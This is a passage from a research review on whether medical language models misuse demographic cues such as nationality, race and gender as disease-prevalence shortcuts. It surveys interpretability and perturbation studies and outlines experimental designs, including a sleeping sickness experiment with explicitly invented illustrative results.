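Ahsan and Wallace did not test whether removal made Gemma worse at questions where ancestry matters, such as those about sickle cell disease, so the model may have lost useful knowledge. An autoencoder with more latents might also separate the two kinds of association. But if models do mix race with clinical concepts, a latent labelled as a symptom or a disease could also carry information about race. Researchers would then have to check every clinical latent for racial information, which would make the labels much less useful.

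Ahsan and Wallace steered and ablated only two small models, both from one family. For gpt-oss-20b, they reported only which passages activated the latent. All their hospital notes came from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so the passages could partly reflect how its staff write. They compared only Black and White patients because there were too few notes on other groups.

Research on larger medical models has mostly mapped other kinds of information. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* used activation patching and other methods to locate ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs in five models. Llama 3.3 70B did most of its processing of medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. Some intermediate layers represented age nonlinearly, sometimes with jumps. Steering adds a fixed direction, so it might work less well for age than it does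 for race.

### Countries inside models

No published study appears to have altered a model's internal representation of a country and measured how its diagnoses changed. Munira and Kabir suggest that country names activate stored associations, which could explain why Qwen3's kidney diagnoses differed between countries, but they examined only the model's answers.

The closest work on clinical text is *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026), which studied how three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represent race in sentences from hospital notes. Some sentences stated the patient's race, and others gave only a language or country. The researchers looked for neurons, individual units inside the MLPs, that promote words related to each racial group. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron they linked to Black patients most strongly promoted the words "tropical", "jungle", "Congo" and "Caribbean".

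That neuron is the closest thing found so far to an internal link between a population and the places where sleeping sickness occurs. But it groups the Congo with the Caribbean, which has no sleeping sickness, and none of the four words names a disease. The set of neurons that included it was also almost inactive when Llama guessed patients' race from their language or country, so a model can contain such a neuron without using it for a particular task.

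Hu and colleagues showed that internal changes could alter racial guesses. From indirect clues alone, Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Russian was the most common language among the White patients in these notes. Reversing the effect of neurons associated with Asian people corrected about 80% of the errors the researchers targeted. However, these neurons were in the last four layers and mainly promoted racial labels, so the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing "Asian". The researchers did not test diagnosis.

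*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), a study outside medicine, used sparse autoencoders to examine how models represent 22 countries. It found that countries with similar cultures or locations often shared latents. For example, one latent for olives and olive oil responded to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. If a model had a similar latent linking sleeping sickness to much of Africa, it might associate the disease with Cape Town as well as Uige.

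Gemma 4 31B, a larger and more recent model, also has internal directions for individual African countries. In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) computed directions for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa by averaging the model's activations over sentences about each country's culture and subtracting the average for matching Western sentences. They then added each direction to the model's activations while it answered prompts that named none of these countries. Another model attributed the answers to the chosen country 63 to 81 percentage points more often than when they added a random direction.

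Researchers could apply the same technique to a case description of a patient with a fever and compare how much each country's direction raised the probability of sleeping sickness and of malaria. South Africa, which has no sleeping sickness, would be a useful control. But Said and Shock built their directions from sentences about culture, so adding one might change what the model assumes about the patient's food, language or religion as well as where the patient has been. Directions built from travel histories would represent exposure more closely.

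## Tests that could separate a shortcut from clinical reasoning

When a demographic cue changes a model's answer, a prevalence shortcut is only one possible reason. The table lists five rival explanations and a way to test for each.

| Explanation | How it could change an answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The model gives different answers to the same prompt | Run the unedited case many times |
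| Fragility | Any small change of wording can alter the answer | Make neutral edits of the same size |
| Stigma | The model links a group with something discreditable, such as violence or drug use | Check which answers replace the original ones |
| Assumed access to care | The model assumes that a group uses different clinics or can afford less | Ask about the diagnosis and the next step separately |
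| Warranted use of risk | The cue really does alter the patient's risk | State where the patient has been, and ask clinicians whether the cue still matters |

Several causes can change a model's answers at once. If calling a patient Congolese changes 20 answers out of 100 and a neutral edit (a change of wording with no demographic or medical meaning) changes 15, the nationality may be responsible for only about five.

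### How far wording alone moves answers

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited patients' messages in nine ways that should not have affected their care. They gave the messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or similar follow-up.

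They also measured how often the advice changed between runs of the same unedited message, and subtracted that rate. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points, with margins of error of roughly 2 to 5 points.

| Edit | Extra changes in advice |
|---|---|
| Colourful language ("really", "very") | 12.9 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") | 9.8 |
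| Gender swapped | 7.8 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 |
| Typos | 7.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 |
| All capitals | 5.4 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice only slightly more often than adding typos did, by less than one point. Without the other edits for comparison, readers could easily have attributed the full 7.8-point change after the gender swap to gender. For advice about seeing a clinician, typos had a larger effect than the gender swap (3.1 points compared with 1.7). The models' diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 exam-style cases also fell, by 7.7% after a gender swap and by 8.7% after the researchers inserted extra spaces.

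Some of these edits are not perfectly neutral. The researchers chose typos and extra spaces partly to imitate patients with limited English or little experience with computers, and a model might infer those traits from them. The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The quality of the advice still differed between patients the model guessed were men and those it guessed were women.

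Fragility can also harm one group more than another. When the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. This is unfair to women, but it isn't a prevalence shortcut, because extra spaces have nothing to do with how common a disease is. All four models are now old. The smaller Llama 3 model wrote the gender, uncertain and colourful edits and classified the advice in the replies, so some of the measured changes may come from its mistakes.

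### Repeated runs and neutral edits

Researchers can measure the effect of a demographic cue by comparing a change to the cue with a neutral edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compared to What?* with 919 diagnostic questions for which the patient's gender should not matter. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the gender and 14.1% when they reworded one sentence instead, a difference that chance could explain. A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a difference that chance is less likely to explain. The best estimate of gender's effect on the larger model is therefore about 1.4 percentage points.

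The neutral edit has to be about as large as the demographic one. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about managing at home when researchers reworded 5% of a message, and 14% when they reworded 60%. Replacing "Belgian" with "Congolese" changes one word, so a fair comparison would change one other word.

Repeated runs are necessary but do not replace neutral edits. Yang and colleagues also retested 100 cases from MedPerturb, a dataset of similar edits by some of the researchers who wrote *The Medium is the Message*. They examined 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than random variation, but in 12 of those 14, its effect was not detectably larger than that of rewording. Swapping or removing gender never had a detectably larger effect than rewording.

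The method can detect a strong effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But with only 100 cases, it could have missed a small effect on medical advice. Some rewordings may also have changed the medical meaning, which would make a real effect of gender harder to detect.

Counting changed answers can also hide a consistent bias. Suppose a gender swap changes 15 answers in 100, all towards diseases associated with women, while rewording changes 15 in random directions. The totals are equal, but only the gender swap shows a bias. In a test outside medicine, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether people were professors or nurses. Rewriting a biography to describe a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Yet swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7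 percentage points more often than rewording did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of that size to change its answer.

It is therefore better to measure the direction and size of the shift in log-odds. Some commercial models do not provide the answer probabilities this requires, so researchers have to estimate them from many runs.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues found that demographic prefixes changed a fifth of answers. They call their method a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention. A matched neutral prefix would have made the test more informative.

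### Identity, residence and recent exposure

A test also has to vary the patient's identity separately from where the patient lives and has been. *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!* (Adiba and Beheshti, 2025) generates questions by changing combinations of age, gender and location. One question describes a 66-year-old man with a fever and a rash who lives in Johannesburg and recently visited a safari park. The model's reasoning is that the park is rural, rural areas have disease-carrying insects and ticks, and he may have tick-bite fever or malaria.

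This reasoning is sensible if it starts from the visit, but would be a mistake if it started from his living in Johannesburg or from his race. An experiment that changes several of these details together cannot show which one the model used. Aljohani and colleagues avoided this problem in their triage experiment by adding only one phrase at a time to each child's record.

For sleeping sickness, researchers could measure how much the word "Congolese" shifts a model's answer in two versions of the same case. If the first version omits travel history, some shift is warranted, because a Congolese patient is more likely than a Belgian one to have visited an affected district. The second version would include a full travel history, after which nationality adds almost nothing. If the shift disappears in the second version, the model was probably using nationality to fill in missing information,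 but if it remains, the model was using nationality in place of the patient's actual exposure.

Asiedu and colleagues ran part of this test with their racial variants of the Uige case, but the solved example in their prompt makes the result hard to use.

### Weak and decisive evidence

The earlier example of two patients showed that a difference in prior risk can decide the diagnosis when the findings are ambiguous, but not once a laboratory has found the parasite. Researchers can therefore add decisive evidence to a case and check whether a demographic cue then has less effect on the model's answer.

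This test is better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. If the patient's nationality still changes the diagnosis after the model receives decisive evidence, the model has given that evidence too little weight. If the effect fades, the model may have used the risk correctly, or it may have exaggerated the risk, but not enough to outweigh the evidence.

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 69,000 items by changing only the patient's pronouns in each case and also making versions with one important symptom missing. They measured how similar GPT-4.1's written reasoning stayed across the pronouns. Researchers could use the same design to look for a prevalence shortcut by checking whether changing the pronouns shifts answers more when a symptom is missing.

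*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) removed the clinical evidence and gave models only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender, which isolates what they have learned about the group. The paper concludes that some of the accuracy models gained from demographic information may come from unstable shortcuts. A prompt with no findings can reveal an exaggerated prior, but not whether the model would still rely on it given a full case.

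A model that uses risk soundly should also be uncertain when the evidence is weak. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* argues that because many men have conditions that are more common in women, the answers of a system that reflected real rates should vary somewhat from case to case. However, a model that always names the most likely disease would give the same answer every time and still be using the rates correctly. Asking the model for probabilities would avoid this problem.

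Another approach is to ask the model which evidence would change its answer. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In one failure, the patient was a young man with an inflamed bowel, and GPT-4o mini had to make a different biopsy finding correct. It proposed the patient's sex as the deciding detail and changed it to female, but its own answer to the edited case stayed the same.

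### MedQA-MM as a working example

MedQA-MM, the study with the Spanish interpreter case, is the most complete example of an audit for suspected shortcuts. Wang and colleagues examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images. Thirteen versions of open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the images and 54.0% without them, so they could answer many of the questions from the text alone.

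The researchers require progressively stronger evidence before they treat a cue as a shortcut:

1. A search rule or a language model flags a possible cue, such as the patient's nationality.
2. Models can still answer the question when part of it is missing, such as the image.
3. Models' answers change when the researchers remove the cue and keep the medical content the same.
4. Medical experts agree that the edited question is still valid and that the edit reduced the shortcut.

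For demographic and social cues, the researchers found 302 questions in which they could remove or generalise a detail such as race, language, migration or occupation without changing the correct answer. They ran 17 model configurations ten times on each version of the questions. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the models' explanations had relied on the cue. They counted a use of the cue as harmful if the model was right with the cue and wrong without it.

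| Model family | Configurations | Average change in accuracy without the cue, in points | Share of cue uses that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | −0.02 | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 6 | −1.29 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 5 | +0.05 | 2.9% |
| MedGemma | 3 | +0.26 | 5.8% |

A model can use a cue in its explanation without its answer depending on that cue. MedGemma's explanations used the cues about four times as often as GPT-5.4's, but a smaller share of those uses was harmful. Individual models varied more than the averages suggest. The smallest Qwen3.5 model lost 3.08 points of accuracy without the cues, and 20.4% of its cue uses were harmful. Qwen3-VL-30B gained 1.46 points without them, and 2.2% of its uses were harmful. The harmful share was 15.2% for the full-size GPT-5.4.

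Cues about geography, rural life or migration were harmful in the largest share of uses, 15 of 74 (20.3%). Cues about race, ethnicity and origin were harmful in 69 of 372 uses (18.5%), and cues about money and access to care in 2 of 40 (5.0%). There were too few uses of geography cues to show that they are harmful more often than race cues.

The harmful share is an imperfect measure of dependence. It leaves out cues that led a model to a wrong answer, which are the greater danger to patients. Wang and colleagues also did not compare these 302 edits with neutral ones, so the share includes some changes that would have happened anyway.

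The researchers tracked where changed answers went only for a different shortcut, choosing the longest option. In 306 questions where the right answer was the longest, they lengthened one or two of the wrong answers. Models then chose the lengthened wrong answers 9.5 percentage points more often and the other wrong answers 2.9 points less often. If the edit had only made the questions harder, the extra errors should have spread across all the wrong answers.

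The same check would be useful for demographic cues, but the study has only individual examples, which the researchers chose because the effect was strong. In one, GPT-5.4-mini correctly diagnosed a rare lung tumour. When the researchers added that the patient was Black, the model changed its diagnosis to sarcoidosis, and its explanation was that being Black made sarcoidosis more likely.

That answer was the disease linked to the group, which makes fragility a less likely explanation. But the model may still have used the difference in risk appropriately. By the US rates given earlier, the log-odds of sarcoidosis are about 1.0 higher for a Black adult than for a White one, which could legitimately reverse a close decision. To know whether the model exaggerated this difference, researchers would need to measure the shift in its log-odds for sarcoidosis and compare it with 1.0.

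### Asking clinicians what is relevant

Someone also has to decide whether each cue is relevant to each question. In MedQA-MM, a language model sorted the cues into categories such as incidental, essential and legitimate prior. It was told to exclude any cue related to exposure or infection risk, and not to treat a need for a Spanish interpreter as evidence of travel, an inference GPT-5.4-mini later made. Medical experts reviewed 50 of the 302 edited questions and approved all of them.

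Excluding questions about exposure makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes the questions most like the sleeping sickness example. For those questions, a yes-or-no judgement of whether the cue is relevant is too crude. Clinicians could instead estimate how much the cue should change the odds of a diagnosis, given the rest of the case, and that estimate would serve as the warranted shift. Several clinicians should estimate it independently, because their disagreement would show how precisely the warranted shift can be defined.

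### A sleeping sickness experiment

The tests can be combined in one small experiment. No one appears to have run it, and all the results below are invented.

The patient is a 34-year-old man who grew up in Brussels and has recurring fever, headaches and tiredness. In the first version, he is Belgian, and his only trip to Africa was a week in Kinshasa five years ago. The second replaces "a week" with "seven days". The third replaces "Belgian" with "Congolese". In the fourth, he is Belgian but spent the past year in a Congolese village where sleeping sickness still occurs.

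Each wording has a version with only these weak symptoms and a version with decisive evidence, in which two laboratories have independently found the sleeping sickness parasite in his blood. The researchers ask the model for the most likely diagnosis 100 times for each of the eight versions. The table shows how many of the answers were sleeping sickness.

| Wording | Weak evidence | Decisive evidence |
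|---|---|---|
| Belgian, a week in Kinshasa | 2 | 99 |
| Belgian, seven days in Kinshasa | 4 | 98 |
| Congolese, a week in Kinshasa | 21 | 99 |
| Belgian, a year in an affected village | 34 | 100 |

With weak evidence, the first wording gives the starting rate. Chance could easily explain the difference between 2 and 4, so the neutral edit has no detectable effect. If nationality had no more effect than that edit, a gap as large as the one between 4 and the Congolese patient's 21 would appear less than once in a thousand experiments. The two men have the same upbringing and travel history, so their true risks are nearly equal and most of the increase is unwarranted. The changed answers also named a disease linked to the region. Together, these results would be good evidence of a prevalence shortcut.

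The man who spent a year in the village has a higher risk, so the model is right to give sleeping sickness more weight. But 34 is probably too many. On the earlier illustrative figures, a resident of an affected district with vague symptoms has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having it, and malaria is much more likely. A good answer would name something else as the most likely diagnosis and recommend a blood test for the parasite.

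When the evidence is decisive, the model is almost always right for all four wordings, so it gives the laboratory result enough weight. The 21 in the other column is still a problem. If the figures with decisive evidence had been 99 for the Congolese patient and 70 for the Belgian patient with the same travel history, the model would have let a prior override the evidence.

A few additions would make the experiment more convincing:

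- Calling the man South African would show whether the model links the disease with the places where it occurs or with Africa in general, since South Africa has no sleeping sickness.
- Counting malaria diagnoses would show whether the cue raised one disease or every disease the model associates with Africa.
- Asking separately what the patient should do next would reveal assumptions about access to care.
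- Several neutral edits would be better than one, which might happen to be unusually harmless.

The researchers would also need to test many different cases. Running this patient's case a hundred times reduces the uncertainty about how the model answers it, but does not show how the model would answer for another patient.

### Linking the shift to the training text

Even a clear shortcut in this experiment would not show that it came from co-occurrence in the training text. Ablating a latent would not show this either, because it can reveal that a stored link affects an answer but not how the model acquired the link. One way to investigate the source is a regression, which estimates how well several factors together predict an outcome:

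shift = *a* + *b* × ln(prevalence ratio) + *c* × ln(co-occurrence ratio) + error

Each data point is one disease and one pair of populations, A and B. The shift is the model's log-odds of the disease with cue A minus its log-odds with cue B. The prevalence ratio is the disease's true prevalence in A divided by that in B. The co-occurrence ratio is the share of A's mentions in the training text that appear near a mention of the disease, divided by the same share for B. Using shares corrects for how often people write about each population.

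For rare diseases with equally informative findings in both populations, a model would have *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 if it followed real risk exactly, and *b* = 0 and a positive *c* if it followed only the text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this set-up. It describes a model's prior in terms of how often two things occur together in its training text, relative to how often one of them occurs. A shortcut arises when that frequency favours one answer and the evidence in the prompt favours another.

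Outside medicine, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied how OLMo models represent facts such as a country's largest city. How simply a model encoded a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two terms of a fact appeared together in the pretraining data. The correlations with the frequencies of the separate terms were 0.66 and 0.59, which suggests that co-occurrence is the better predictor.

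*Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) used a regression to predict when four models would give biased answers about colour. An increase of one standard deviation in the imbalance of training frequencies multiplied the odds of bias by 5.7 to 9.3. But frequency alone ranked a biased answer above an unbiased one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Co-occurrence may likewise influence diagnoses without predicting most of them.

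### Why the diseases must be chosen carefully

The regression can separate the effects of prevalence and co-occurrence only if their ratios differ for some of the diseases. Suppose both ratios are 10 for every disease, and the model's log-odds always shift by ln 10, or about 2.3. The data would fit equally well whether the shift depended on prevalence, on co-occurrence in the text, or on both with equal weight.

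Even a strong correlation between the two ratios makes *b* and *c* harder to estimate precisely. At a correlation of 0.95, their uncertainty is about three times as large as with no correlation, so researchers would need roughly ten times as much data for the same precision.

Compared with White Americans, Black Americans have more diabetes and slightly less mental illness in the figures described earlier, but the Pile's text links them more closely with mental illness than with diabetes. If the patient in a case were changed from White to Black, a model that followed prevalence would shift further towards diabetes than towards mental illness, by about 0.5 in log-odds. A model that followed the text would shift further towards mental illness, by about 0.3.

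A test using sleeping sickness would be more informative if it compared African countries with each other. Africa and Europe would be a poor comparison, because the disease is both much more common in Africa and mentioned with it much more often. Senegal and Rwanda had gone more than a decade without a reported case, but older text may still connect them with the disease. A model that followed current risk would distinguish sharply between these two countries and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while a model that followed the text might not.

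Inaccurate prevalence figures could also bias the regression. Writers mention common diseases somewhat more often, so co-occurrence contains some information about true prevalence. If the official figures are poor, co-occurrence may appear to influence a model's answers when those answers actually track the true risk. This is a serious concern for sleeping sickness, because health authorities count only the cases they detect.

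### What controlled training would add

A regression shows only a correlation. To test for causation, researchers would have to change the training text and retrain the model, as Nadkarni and colleagues did for facts such as national capitals. For populations and diseases, this test has only been proposed.

Researchers could add documents about invented diseases in invented countries to a small model's training text. The documents would state each disease's rate in each country, and the researchers would vary how often the disease and country names appeared together independently of that rate. Prevalence and co-occurrence would then be unrelated, which is almost impossible to arrange with real diseases.

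Researchers could train models on texts that vary how often a country and a disease are mentioned together but always state the same disease rate. They could then give each model cases that differ only in the patient's country. If more mentions produced a larger shift in the answers, co-occurrence would be the cause. The researchers could then add more sentences giving the correct rates and see whether the shortcut weakened. Chan and colleagues' work on comparing countries suggests it might, since their small models learned correct comparisons only when the text contained enough correct answers.

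Training a leading commercial model several times for such an experiment would be extremely expensive, so the first results would probably come from small models and might not apply to large ones. In the Pile experiments, larger models' rankings tended to match the text less closely, so a shortcut that was strong in a small model could be weaker in a large one.
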